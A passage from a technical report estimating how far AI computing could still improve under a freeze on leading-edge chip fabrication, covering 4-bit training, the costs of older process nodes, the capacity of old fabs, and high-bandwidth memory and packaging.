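Designers can still save some area and energy on these other parts. *MIAO* (2026) also shortens the intermediate sums, which reduces the arithmetic array's area by 32% to 39% and its energy use by 24% to 36%. The language models tested became up to about 1% worse at predicting text. *INT v.s. FP* (2025) estimates that a unit handling 8-bit and 4-bit whole numbers would be about 34% smaller than its floating-point equivalent at the same speed. Shorter sums and whole numbers each give a one-off saving, and the two savings probably overlap because both simplify the adding-up stage.

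### Training at 4 bits and below

Hardware that supports 4-bit numbers makes training cheaper only if the resulting model is good enough. Rounding introduces errors at every step, and they can build up over a long training run. Until 2025, it was unclear whether a large model could be trained at 4 bits.

Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) compares two 12-billion-parameter models trained on 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, one with 4-bit arithmetic and the other with 8-bit. The 4-bit model's loss, its error in predicting text, was less than 1% higher for most of the run and slightly over 1.5% higher at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model did somewhat worse at coding, which Nvidia suspects was noise. Nvidia has since trained Nemotron 3 Super with 4-bit arithmetic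 on B200s for all 25 trillion tokens, according to its training guide *Stage 0*.

"4-bit training" still does some of its arithmetic at higher precision. Nvidia kept about 15% of the layers at higher precision, and training failed when it did not. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) combined the best techniques so far and found the same limit. With the last 15% of layers at 16 bits, a model with 8 billion parameters finished with a loss less than 1.2% higher than that of an equivalent model trained at 16 bits. With every layer at 4 bits, training broke down after 300 billion tokens.

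These exceptions reduce the speedup considerably. Nvidia's GB200 does 4-bit arithmetic four times as fast as 16-bit, but if 15% of the work does not speed up, the whole job runs only 1 / (0.85/4 + 0.15) = 2.8 times as fast. The GB300 does 4-bit arithmetic six times as fast as 16-bit, but the job runs only 3.4 times as fast. Many developers already train at 8 bits, which is twice as fast as 16, so their remaining gain is 1.4-fold on the GB200 or 1.7-fold on the GB300. The gain would be larger if the sensitive layers could run at 8 bits, as Nvidia suggests they might. These figures leave out attention and some other parts of the model, which also stay at higher precision and make the real gain smaller.

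Going below 4 bits looks unattractive. Frantar and colleagues estimated how much a parameter is worth when both the weights and the numbers passed between layers have fewer bits:

| Bits | Worth of a parameter, relative to 16 bits | Times the gain in speed, if speed doubles when bits halve | Times the gain in speed, if speed quadruples when bits halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.857 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
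| 4 | 0.747 | 3.0 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.289 | 2.3 | 18 |
| 1 | 0.067 | 1.1 | 17 |

The last two columns show the value of a parameter multiplied by the speed-up, a rough measure of overall benefit. If speed doubles each time the number of bits is halved, as it has on most hardware so far, 4 bits is the best choice. For 2 bits to be best, speed would have to quadruple instead, which is unlikely given the size of the accumulation stage.

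Other work from 2025 reaches similar conclusions. *QuEST* (2025) trains models with 1-bit weights but still finds 4 bits close to optimal for realistic amounts of training data. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) puts the best trade-off between cost and performance at 4 to 8 bits. Some models work with fewer bits, but *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which models at 2 bits or fewer needed more training data, and in which it was better to spend about 90% of the training budget at full precision before switching. Such low precision helps people who run the finished model but does little to make training cheaper.

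It is less clear whether 4 bits will remain the best choice for the largest models. Most earlier formulas treat rounding as if it made the model smaller or removed some of its data, so a developer could make up for it by adding more of either. Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, add two terms for errors that never go away:

L = (A(ρ_N N)^−α + B(ρ_D D)^−β)^γ + ε_f + ε_b + E

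Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The two ρ factors shrink N and D to account for rounding. The ε terms are the permanent errors from the two halves of each training step, making a prediction and learning from it. E is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other letters are fitted constants. As N and D grow, the first part of the formula shrinks but the ε terms do not, so rounding matters more in larger runs. Under this formula, the best precision therefore rises with the training budget.

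If that is right, frontier developers would keep more of their models at 8 bits, and the gain from 4-bit hardware would shrink. But Kim and colleagues fitted the formula to models with less than a billion parameters, far smaller than those Nvidia has trained at 4 bits. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of methods kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, more than four times the length of Kim and colleagues' longest run. Nvidia's long runs are stronger evidence that 4-bit training is practical, though they do not show that it is the cheapest way to reach a given quality.

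### How much design could still add at a fixed node

The one-off gains are easiest to estimate for a chip that currently trains at 8 bits, such as the B200 or GB300. Moving to 4 bits makes training 1.4 to 2.3 times as fast. The upper figure assumes a GB300 that keeps its sensitive layers at 8 bits. Frantar and colleagues estimate that parameters are about 13% less effective at 4 bits than at 8, which reduces the gain to between 1.2 and 2 times. Simplifying the arithmetic circuits might shrink them by a third. If they fill between a quarter and half of the die, a chip of the same size could then do 1.1 to 1.2 times as much work. Sparsity could multiply the gain by up to 1.7, but quite possibly would add nothing, because Frantar and colleagues did not test it together with short formats.

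These gains multiply to between 1.3× and 4×. The upper end requires all of them to work at once.

Dally is more optimistic and expects about another tenfold gain in efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement, though he gives no date. His main evidence is an experimental 5 nm chip that reached 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, which The Next Platform puts at about ten times the H100's efficiency. But it ran at a very low voltage, where chips are slow. If the lowest voltage corresponds to the lowest clock speed Dally lists, the test chip performs about 2 trillion 4-bit operations per second per square millimetre. The H100 performs 2.4 trillion 8-bit operations per second per square millimetre, even counting the area of all its supporting circuits. The test chip therefore saves electricity but doesn't do more computation per square millimetre of silicon, which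 a fabrication freeze would make scarce.

Better software can also get more out of existing chips. According to Dally, software alone made Nvidia's A100s up to 2.5 times as fast on standard training tests in two and a half years. This adds to the estimate above by raising the share of peak speed that a training run achieves. That share can't exceed 100%, so a run already at 40% of peak could speed up by at most 2.5× this way.

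The evidence suggests repeatable gains of between 0% and 10% a year, with 5% a reasonable middle value. Fuchs and Wentzlaff's argument implies the low end for a mature field, and their graphics results range from a slight decline to about 6% a year. Nvidia's AI chips have improved by 6% to 9% a year at a fixed number format, and the same-node comparisons gave 7% and 9% per square millimetre. It is hard to know whether such a rate would last. Designers would have more time with each node, which should help at first, and AI models keep changing in ways that create new things to optimise. Bitcoin chips are a pessimistic guide because Bitcoin's calculation never changes. But AI chips have been used mainly to multiply large matrices for a decade, and engineers have studied that operation intensively. Over ten years, gains of 5% a year would multiply computing per unit of silicon by 1.6, and gains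 of 10% would multiply it by 2.6.

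## Building AI chips on older process nodes

A leading-edge shutdown would force designers to build AI chips at 7 nm, 16 nm or even 28 nm. Those chips would do less computation per dollar. The size of the drop depends mainly on how much electricity the older transistors use and on whether buyers pay today's prices or prices closer to production cost.

### Khan and Mann's cost model

The best-known estimate of the cost of making and running a chip at older nodes comes from *AI Chips* (Khan and Mann, 2020), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The estimate is for a hypothetical chip with 90.7 billion transistors, which would cover 610 mm² at 5 nm.

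The model begins with TSMC's investment in its fabs, divided by the number of wafers they can process in a year. It writes off 25.29% of the remaining value each year. It then assumes that this capital cost makes up 24.93% of the wafer's price, TSMC's average from 2004 to 2018. For a new 5 nm fab, the steps are:

capital used up per wafer = $16,746 × 0.2529 = $4,235

price per wafer = $4,235 / 0.2493 = $16,988

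CSET's figures for four nodes in 2020 are below. Dividing the wafer price by the chip price gives the number of chips per wafer.

| | 16/12 nm | 10 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of mass production | 2015 | 2017 | 2018 | 2020 |
| Capital used up per wafer | $993 | $1,494 | $2,330 | $4,235 |
| Price per wafer | $3,984 | $5,992 | $9,346 | $16,988 |
| Chips per wafer | 12 | 22 | 40 | 71 |
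| Price per chip | $331 | $274 | $233 | $238 |

Design, packaging and electricity add further costs. *Why AI Chips Matter* (Khan, 2020) reports that, because of electricity costs, state-of-the-art chips are at least ten times as cost-effective as older ones over three years. Buteau, summarising a 2026 paper by Wenqiang Lu, gives a ratio of about 33 between the newest and oldest nodes.

Khan counts everything at 16 nm and below as state of the art, so the tenfold cost penalty applies only to chips made on older nodes. It doesn't imply that a shutdown would make AI ten times more expensive. In the table, the silicon for a 16/12 nm chip costs 39% more than for a 5 nm chip, while a 7 nm chip's silicon costs slightly less than the 5 nm chip's.

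The penalty may be somewhat larger than this. *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices* (Jones, 2020) argues that the model's prices are too low at 90 nm and too high at 5 nm. Jones notes that TSMC writes off equipment in equal parts over five years, after which the charge drops to zero, and that its profit margins differ between nodes. He sells a competing cost model, but his point about depreciation is based on TSMC's published accounting rules.

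More recent wafer prices show a similar spread. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, puts an H100 wafer at about $16,000 and the 14 nm wafer used by the chip company Groq at probably less than $6,000. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) assumes $4,500 for a 28 nm wafer. *The Compute Core*, a weak source because it is an unsigned web page, gives about $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer and 50% more for a 2 nm one.

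### The cost of a transistor since 28 nm

There is good evidence that the decline in the cost of making a transistor slowed sharply or stopped at the 28 nm node, around 2011. New nodes had cut that cost by 20% to 30% a year for decades, and if they had kept doing so, going back a few nodes would be ruinously expensive.

3DTested's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports that Milind Shah of Google showed a chart at an industry conference in which the cost of 100 million transistors is flat or rising after 28 nm. *Cost of transistors* reproduces figures that the chip designer Marvell gave investors in 2020, in which the rapid fall in cost also ends at 28 nm.

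Other estimates show a further decline in cost per transistor. In Khan and Mann's model, it falls by 30% between 16/12 nm and 7 nm and then levels off. *Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM, estimates a 48% fall between 12 nm and 5 nm, with almost no further gain at 3 nm. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, thinks the cost has started to rise. He estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI die cost about $5.40 at 5 nm and about $11 at A16, TSMC's node after 2 nm. He is more confident of the direction than of the figures.

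The estimates differ partly because some start from wafer prices and others from manufacturing costs, and because a new node is expensive until its yields improve. The disagreement matters less for a shutdown than it might seem. A 16 nm transistor costs only 2.2 times as much as a 5 nm one on the figures least favourable to old nodes, those in *Defying Moore*, and no more than a 5 nm one if Shah is right.

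### The same work at 5 nm, 7 nm and 16 nm

Nvidia's B200, for example, has 208 billion transistors made on a process in TSMC's 5 nm family. Running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, it would perform about 1.1 × 10²³ operations in four years. It sells for about $40,000. Epoch AI estimates that it costs $5,700 to $7,300 to produce, according to Live in the Future, which gives a midpoint of $6,500. The logic silicon accounts for about $1,100 of the production cost at Bajarin's figure of $5.40 per billion transistors. Memory, packaging and testing make up most of the rest.

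Suppose a manufacturer built the same circuits from older transistors and ran them at the same clock speed. By the ratios in *Defying Moore*, 7 nm transistors would cost 1.2 times as much as 5 nm ones and use 1.4 times as much power, while 16 nm transistors would cost 2.2 times as much and use 3 times as much power. The table assumes that the B200 draws 1 kW, that cooling and power delivery add 40%, and that electricity costs $0.08 per kWh. The market price of each older-node version is the B200's price plus the extra cost of silicon.

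| Cost of about 1.1 × 10²³ operations | 5 nm | 7 nm | 16 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic silicon | $1,100 | $1,300 | $2,500 |
| Whole chip at production cost | $6,500 | $6,700 | $7,900 |
| Whole chip at market price | $40,000 | $40,200 | $41,400 |
| Electricity over four years | $3,900 | $5,600 | $11,800 |
| **Total at market price** | $43,900 | $45,800 | $53,200 |
| **Total at production cost** | $10,400 | $12,300 | $19,700 |

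If chips are bought at market prices, the work costs 4% more at 7 nm and 21% more at 16 nm. If they are bought at production cost, it costs 18% more at 7 nm and 89% more at 16 nm. The extra electricity is the same in both cases, but it raises the total by a larger percentage at production cost because that price excludes Nvidia's profit margin.

Data on real training runs support the market-price result. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) finds that energy averages 9% of the combined cost of hardware and energy, so tripling the energy cost would add 18% to the total. *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*, which prices a 400-megawatt data centre over three years, treats the cost of electricity as almost negligible.

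Differences in electricity prices matter mainly to those who get chips at production cost. Powell's *The Tortoise and the Hare in AI* puts industrial electricity at about $0.12 per kWh in the United States and as little as $0.04 in parts of China. At production cost, the 16 nm chip's total cost is 2.1 times the 5 nm chip's at the American electricity price and 1.6 times at the Chinese price. A state that makes its own chips therefore faces the largest cost penalty from using the older node, but cheap electricity can offset part of it.

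The table leaves out the cost of the data centre, so it understates the cost of using older nodes. The 16 nm hardware draws three times the power, so it needs roughly three times the cooling equipment and electrical supply. If a data centre costs $10 million per megawatt and lasts 15 years, four years of use add about $3,700 to the 5 nm column and $11,200 to the 16 nm column. The 16 nm hardware then costs 35% more than the 5 nm hardware at market prices and 2.2 times as much at production cost.

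Older nodes also require more dies to reach the same transistor count. Pellauer's *Programmable Accelerators* lists the transistor counts of three large Nvidia chips: 54.2 billion at 7 nm, 21.1 billion at 12 nm and 7.1 billion at 28 nm. Matching the B200's 208 billion would take about four of the 7 nm chips, ten of the 12 nm chips or 29 of the 28 nm chips. More dies need more packaging, and if they do not fit in one package, they also need more servers and network links. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* attributes 46% of the total cost to the servers and network around the AI chips, slightly more than to the chips themselves.

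One simplification instead overstates the extra power a chip needs on an older node. The table multiplies all of the chip's power by the same ratio, including the part used to access external memory. *Exstill* (2026) cites measurements in which that access took as much energy at 7 nm as at 45 nm.

The penalty becomes severe at 28 nm because of electricity, though the silicon would still be cheap. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* puts a working 520 mm² die at $52 to $65, so enough dies to match the B200's transistor count would cost about $2,000 or less. But *Ovonic switches enable energy-efficient dendrite-like computing* (2025) gives 290 picojoules per operation for Nvidia's K20, a 28 nm chip from 2012, and 20 for the H100. Applying that ratio to the B200 would raise the cost of four years of electricity from $3,900 to about $57,000. Some of the difference comes from better design, which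 engineers could carry back to 28 nm. If design accounts for half of it, the same work would still cost more than three times as much as at 5 nm, with both chips priced at production cost.

### What better design could recover

*Defying Moore* argues that older nodes give up much less than their transistors suggest, because AI chips spend a lot of time waiting for data. It divides a job into work limited by arithmetic, by memory bandwidth and by delays, and calculates the gain from a new node as:

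speedup = 1 / (r_c/s_c + r_bw/s_bw + r_l/s_l)

The overall speedup depends on the share of time each kind of work takes (r) and how much the new node speeds it up (s). Going from 12 nm to 3 nm makes arithmetic up to 14.5 times as fast on a die of the same size, but memory bandwidth does not change. If arithmetic takes 64% of the time and delays take 10%, the whole job runs only 2.9 times as fast. Going from 12 nm to 5 nm makes it 2.6 times as fast, and going to 7 nm makes it 2.0 times as fast.

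The estimated gain of 2.9 times from 12 nm to 3 nm is sensitive to the assumption that 64% of the time goes to arithmetic. That figure comes from running BERT, a 2018 language model, on a hypothetical 3 nm chip. A slower chip spends more of its time on arithmetic. In the article's measurements on Nvidia's V100, a real 12 nm chip, BERT spent 72% of its time on arithmetic, which raises the gain to about 3.2 times. A training run that kept the arithmetic units busy 90% of the time, with memory taking the rest, would gain about 6 times. Large developers work hard to keep those units busy, so 2.9 is probably too low for the runs that a halt is meant to prevent.

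The article also simulates a specialised 12 nm design called Galileo. One version matches the peak speed of Nvidia's 7 nm A100 with a die 40% smaller, and trains a set of standard benchmark models 2.2 times as fast on average. A larger version trains them 1.1 times as fast as the 5 nm H100, with three times the energy efficiency. These results suggest that a new 12 nm design could rival a general-purpose chip made two nodes later.

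But nobody has manufactured Galileo, and the benchmarks are mostly image, speech and recommendation models that leave GPUs idle much of the time. On BERT, the benchmark closest to today's large language models, the H100 trained faster. The article attributes this to the H100's 8-bit arithmetic, which a 12 nm chip could also use. Galileo would perform better at 5 nm, so it is stronger evidence that Nvidia's designs could be improved than that 12 nm is nearly as good as 5 nm.

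Among AI chips built on older nodes, Nvidia's are the most relevant because they can train large models. The V100 uses about 2.4 joules per trillion 16-bit operations and the A100 about 1.3, compared with 0.44 for the B200. The V100 therefore needs 5.5 times as much energy per operation as the B200, and the A100 2.9 times as much. Both ratios are about twice what the difference in nodes alone would explain. A manufacturer that restarted production of these old designs would therefore make less efficient chips both because of the older node and because the designs lack several years of improvements.

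Groq's 14 nm processor has no external memory. It generates text very quickly because the whole model sits in fast on-chip memory, but each chip holds only 230 MB, so a large model has to be spread across many chips. SemiAnalysis reports that Groq used 576 of them to serve Mixtral, a model that fits on one or two H100s. Wccftech nevertheless claims in a headline that Groq's inference chips beat Nvidia's Blackwell by 5x on cost, and Nvidia licensed Groq's technology at the end of 2025. An old node can evidently compete at inference when the design suits the job. Training is harder to fit into such small memories because it has to store much more data for each parameter.

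*Breaking the Memory Wall for AI Chip with a New Dimension* (2020) reports that Sunrise, a 40 nm chip with memory bonded directly to the logic, beat rivals at 16, 12 and 7 nm on energy and on cost per operation. Sunrise's makers wrote the paper and estimated the rivals' die costs themselves, and their chip performed much less arithmetic per square millimetre than the best rival.

Designers might achieve gains of 5% a year on a fixed node. At that rate, they would need about four years to make up the 21% penalty for 16 nm at market prices and 13 years to make up the 89% penalty at production cost. At 10% a year, they would need two years and seven years, respectively. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that design improvements lower every part of the cost, including memory. One-off gains that old designs missed, such as 4-bit arithmetic, could shorten these times if nobody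 has yet applied them at the older node.

### Would old fabs become cheaper under a freeze?

A freeze could itself plausibly make old nodes cheaper. *Too cheap to matter* (2026) points out that mature chips cost so little because long-established fabs make them with little or no new investment. Jones estimates that manufacturing a wafer costs less than half as much once the equipment is fully written off. Yields also improve with practice, and a frozen fab never has to buy tools for the next node, which is a considerable saving. Bajarin puts the cost of capacity for 50,000 wafers a month at $16 billion for 5 nm and $28 billion to $30 billion for 2 nm and A16.

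Most of these savings have already happened at older nodes. TSMC began mass production at 16 nm in 2015 and at 7 nm in 2018, so under its five-year rule it had written off the first machines for both by 2023. Higher yields would also bring only a limited, one-time gain. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* assumes in its optimistic case that 75% of large 28 nm dies work, so perfect yields would add only a third to output. Its cautious case assumes 55% to 60%, which would let output rise by up to four-fifths.

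Customers also don't receive the whole saving. According to Jones, TSMC and its competitors typically keep part of it, so they earn higher margins on old processes than on new ones. Prices can even rise on fully paid-off lines when demand is strong. In August 2021, during the chip shortage, the Wall Street Journal reported that TSMC planned to charge about 10% more for its most advanced chips and about 20% more for older ones. Fortune (2026) reports that AI demand is now having a similar effect, raising chip prices and drawing shared production lines away from other products. If leading-edge fabs shut down, makers of phone and computer processors would also compete for capacity at old fabs, so prices would probably rise at first.

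Cheaper wafers would do little for AI, and far less than a fall in Nvidia's margin would. Halving the cost of the 16 nm silicon in the worked example would save about $1,250, or 6% of the total at production cost and just over 2% at market prices.

### How many AI chips older fabs could make

Khan, using industry data from 2019, estimates that only 8.5% of the world's chipmaking capacity is in fabs capable of 16 nm or better. Much of the rest is too old to be useful for AI. *Nanomodular Electronics* (2023) estimates that 90% of the chip market uses processes older than 60 nm, where the energy penalty would be even worse than at 28 nm.

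Doing the same computation on older nodes also takes more wafers. In Khan and Mann's model, a wafer yields 71 chips at 5 nm but 12 at 16/12 nm, so replacing one 5 nm wafer takes about six 16/12 nm wafers, or fewer than two 7 nm wafers.

An older fab could make the processor dies for one very large training run in less than two weeks. An H100 has about eight times the 16-bit speed of a V100, which is made on a 12 nm process, so matching 100,000 H100s takes about 790,000 V100s. Roughly 60 dies of the V100's size fit on a wafer. If three-quarters of them work, 790,000 chips require about 17,600 wafers, or 11 days of output from a plant that processes 50,000 a month. The V100s would draw about 240 megawatts, compared with 70 for the H100s, and would be easier for inspectors to find. Each would also need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which a 12 nm fab does not supply.

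Old fabs could not switch to AI chips quickly. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from IAPS, explains that engineers design a chip for one process, using technical data from the fab. A 16 nm plant therefore cannot make a chip from a 5 nm design. According to *Defying Moore*, going from detailed design to a working chip typically takes about 18 months. The masks are a minor expense, at $2 million to $3 million for a 28 nm chip.

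Adding capacity would take longer than converting it. A new fab takes several years, according to Fortune, and *Nanomodular Electronics* notes that nearly all the machines for older nodes are still in use, which makes second-hand ones scarce and expensive. The quickest route would be to take existing lines from other customers and restart production of a chip already designed for those lines. Nvidia has the V100 for 12 nm and the A100 for 7 nm, so a government that wanted AI chips from older fabs might not have to wait the full 18 months if Nvidia cooperated.

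## Packaging and memory as substitutes for smaller transistors

AI chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Engineers can shorten this wait at any process node by using faster memory or by joining several dies closely in one package. Each chip then does more work, but the work becomes cheaper only if the extra memory and packaging cost less than they save. In a modern AI chip, memory and packaging already cost several times as much as the processor silicon.

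### When faster memory makes a chip faster

Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, compare many kinds of AI chip with a simple model in which either arithmetic or memory sets the limit:

achieved speed = the lower of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Operations per byte is the number of calculations a program does with each byte it reads from memory. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second and reads about 3.4 trillion bytes per second, a ratio of about 290 operations per byte. Memory bandwidth limits the speed of programs that fall below this ratio, and arithmetic speed limits the rest.

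Training consists mostly of multiplying large matrices. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes 2n³ operations. Each 16-bit number takes up two bytes, so reading both matrices and writing the result moves 6n² bytes, or one byte for every n/3 operations. For n = 8,192, a typical width for a large model, the chip does about 2,700 operations per byte. The memory could keep up with a chip nine times as fast, so faster memory would not speed up this step. In practice the margin is smaller, because a chip has too little on-chip memory to read each number only once.

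In text generation, by contrast, a model produces one token at a time and has to read all its weights for each one. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the chip does one operation per byte read. At that rate, the H100 reaches 3.4 trillion operations per second, or 0.3% of its peak.

Serving many users together helps because the chip can read each weight once for all of them. But the model also keeps a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for each user's text, and reads it again for every token. For Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, Patel and Singh put the weights at 16 GB and the cache at 537 MB for about 4,000 tokens of text. An H100 with 80 GB of memory has room for about 119 such users. Producing one token for each of them takes about 1.9 trillion operations and reads all 80 GB, which works out to 24 operations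 per byte and limits the chip to 8% of its peak computing rate.

Text generation now matters for training too. Developers improve reasoning models by having them generate attempts at many problems and reinforcing the successful ones. The larger the share of a training run's compute that goes to generating these attempts, the more the run gains from faster memory.

The model gives an upper limit, and real chips can fall well short of it. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) timed three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters serving a single user. The H100 reached only 19% to 31% of the speed its bandwidth allowed, while Nvidia's much smaller L4 reached up to 81%. The H100 evidently spent most of its time on something other than reading memory, and faster memory would not remove those delays.

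Faster memory could speed up the matrix-heavy part of training only modestly. According to *Defying Moore*, BERT spent 72% of its time on arithmetic on a V100, so even infinitely fast memory would have made it at most 1.4 times as fast. The baseline counts peak speed, so it doesn't include such gains, which raise the share of peak that a run achieves. For a run at 40% of peak, faster memory and better software combined could therefore give at most a 2.5× speedup.

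### Stacked memory

High-bandwidth memory gets its speed from a very wide connection. The manufacturer stacks up to 16 memory dies on a base die and connects them with vertical wires through the silicon. The stack sits beside the processor on an interposer, a slab of silicon with fine wiring. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that an HBM4 stack has 2,048 data pins and delivers 2,048 GB per second, compared with 128 GB per second for the first generation in 2013. Bandwidth per stack has therefore grown 24% a year.

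Nvidia's H200 is a good test of what better memory adds, because it is "basically the same silicon as H100" (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia Hopper H200 breaks MLPerf benchmark record with TensorRT*) with 1.4 times the memory bandwidth and nearly 1.8 times the capacity. Nvidia reports that the H200 generates text with Llama 2 70B up to 28% faster than an H100 at the same 700 watts. The gain rises to 43–45% with special cooling and 1,000 watts. Nvidia also says that arithmetic, rather than memory, limited the H200 in this test, so even faster memory would have added little.

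The gain per dollar depends on whether one pays the market price or the production cost. Epoch AI prices this kind of memory at $14 to $17 per GB, so the H200's extra 61 GB costs about $900, or 3% of an H100's market price. A buyer who paid only that much more for an H200 would get about 1.24 times as much text per dollar. But if an H100 costs $3,200 to make, half of Epoch's estimate for the B200, the memory adds 28% to the production cost, which cancels the gain in speed.

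Ma and Patterson find that the price per unit of HBM bandwidth rose 35% from 2023 to 2025 because taller stacks are harder to manufacture. Ordinary DDR4 memory became cheaper over a similar period. However, some improvements need no new memory process. *TileLens* (2026) describes a redesign called RoMe that fetches data in larger blocks and uses the freed address pins to raise bandwidth by 12.5%.

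### Several dies in one package

The B200 joins two processor dies and eight memory stacks using TSMC's CoWoS packaging. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia publishes first Blackwell B200 MLPerf results* reports that one B200 generates 11,264 tokens per second with Llama 2 70B, and one H200 generates 4,488. The B200 is therefore 2.5 times as fast per package but only 1.25 times as fast per die, even though it used 4-bit numbers, which the H200 does not support.

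Joining two dies doubles the arithmetic and roughly doubles the cost. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* gives this breakdown:

| Part of a B200 | Production cost |
|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 |
| Packaging | $1,100 |
| Dies and memory lost in failed packages | about $1,000 |
| Two processor dies | $900 |
| Everything else | about $500 |

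Packaging failures are expensive because the manufacturer cannot recover the dies or the memory. Epoch estimates that 65% to 95% of packages work. If all of them did, the B200 would cost about $5,400 to make, and each dollar of production cost would buy 1.2 times as much computing. The saving would be less than 3% of a market price of $40,000.

Dividing a processor into smaller dies also reduces waste, since a defect then spoils less silicon. Epoch's central estimate is that 60% of the B200's dies work. If defects fall at random, 77% of dies half that size would work. But processor silicon is a small part of the chip's total cost, so this would save only about $200 per chip, before any extra packaging costs.

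### Wafers bonded face to face

Graphcore's Bow processor, released in 2022, is the clearest example of a gain at a fixed node. Graphcore took its existing 7 nm chip and bonded it face to face with a second wafer containing capacitors, which store charge close to the circuits and steady the power supply. According to SiliconANGLE (2022), this let Graphcore raise the clock speed from 1.325 to 1.8 GHz, an increase of 36%. SemiAnalysis describes the chip's design, die size and transistor count as effectively identical to its predecessor's, and its cost as similar.

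Toon and Knowles (2022), in *The WoW Factor*, claim up to 40% more performance and 16% better power efficiency at the same price, which implies about 20% more power. They ran Graphcore, and "up to" means typical gains were smaller. Fixing a chip's power supply is also a one-time gain. Nvidia's chips may have less to gain, since the H200 ran only 11% to 14% faster with 43% more power.

Bonding memory to a processor could help text generation more. Ma and Patterson say that moving the processor into HBM's base die would keep the same bandwidth while using a third to half of the power, and that custom designs could go further. The main obstacle is heat, because a stack has less surface to cool. They suggest running the processor slowly, which suits text generation but would give up arithmetic speed that training needs. Bonding whole wafers also means the manufacturer can't discard bad dies before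 bonding. If 60% of the dies on each of two wafers work, only 36% of the bonded pairs will.

### Wafer-scale chips and optical links

Cerebras makes a whole wafer into one processor instead of cutting it into chips, so data can cross between regions without leaving the silicon. This adds no transistors, so any saving has to come from moving data more efficiently. At the defect rate that Epoch's B200 estimate implies, Cerebras's 46,000 mm² of silicon would contain about 30 defects, so the design needs spare circuits and wiring that can bypass the faulty ones. The wafer also concentrates the heat of dozens of chips in one place.

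The main weakness of wafer-scale chips is memory capacity. The WSE-3, which Cerebras announced in 2024, has 44 GB of on-chip memory, while Llama 2 70B takes up 140 GB at 16 bits. Ma and Patterson write that language models soon outgrew the on-chip memory of both Cerebras and Groq chips, and that both companies had to add external memory. A wafer-scale chip can be extremely fast for a model that fits in its memory, but that speed is weak evidence that it would make training large models cheaper.

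Optical links carry data between chips as light, which travels further than an electrical signal in copper before it fades. They could let many more chips work closely together. The nearest measurement is of a rack that still uses copper, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which connects 72 GPUs. It generated text with Llama 3.1 405B up to 30 times as fast as a server with eight H200s, according to AIwire (2025), or up to 3.3 times as fast per GPU. Newer chips account for most of this, since a single B200 was 2.8 times as fast as each GPU in an eight-H200 server on Llama 2 70B. That leaves a factor of about 1.2, though the comparison mixes two models. The rack's extra switches and cables also cost money.

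| Technique | Measured gain in speed | Effect on computing per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Faster, larger memory (H200) | 1.28× at the same power | About 1.24× at market prices, none at production cost |
| Two dies in a package (B200) | 2.5× per package, 1.25× per die, with shorter numbers | Small |
| Power-delivery wafer (Bow) | Up to 1.4× | Up to 1.4×, once |
| Linking 72 GPUs (NVL72) | Roughly 1.2× per GPU | Unclear |

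### HBM supply and prices in 2026

Memory has become the most expensive part of an AI chip and one of the hardest to obtain. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. It also reports that in 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM, but only about 12% of its 3 to 5 nm logic production. Memory and packaging therefore limited the number of AI chips more than leading-edge fabs did.

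The shortage has since become worse. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all HBM. Maruccia, in *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*, cites an estimate that supply will meet only about 60% of demand by the end of 2027, and reports that SK Group's chairman expects the shortage to last through 2030. The market research firm TrendForce estimates in *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) that HBM will take up 22% of memory wafers by the end of 2026 but provide only 9% of the bits, which means each bit of HBM uses almost three times as much wafer as a bit of ordinary memory.

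*HBM prices set to double in 2027* (Han, 2026) reported in July 2026 that HBM prices could more than double the following year. TrendForce now forecasts a 121% rise in the average price, according to udn's Chinese-language report *HBM供應吃緊 上修2027年價格展望 預估ASP年增達121%*. Part of that rise reflects a shift to newer, more expensive types of HBM. If the price of the B200's memory rose by 121%, the chip's production cost would increase from $6,400 to about $10,800, including the memory lost in failed packages. Computing per dollar of production cost would fall by about 40%. Designers improving chips by 5% a year would need almost 11 years to make up the difference.

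Chip companies are responding by using less memory. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reports that Nvidia is considering stacks of 8 memory dies instead of 12 for its Rubin Ultra chip. The shorter stacks cost less each but 10% to 20% more per bit, because each still needs its own base die.

Prices at this level could distort estimates of progress under a freeze. If a freeze began during the shortage and memory prices later returned to normal, computing per dollar would rise substantially without any technical improvement. A cap on AI chip production could bring prices down quickly, because AI chips use nearly all the HBM.

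### Whether a freeze would cover memory and packaging

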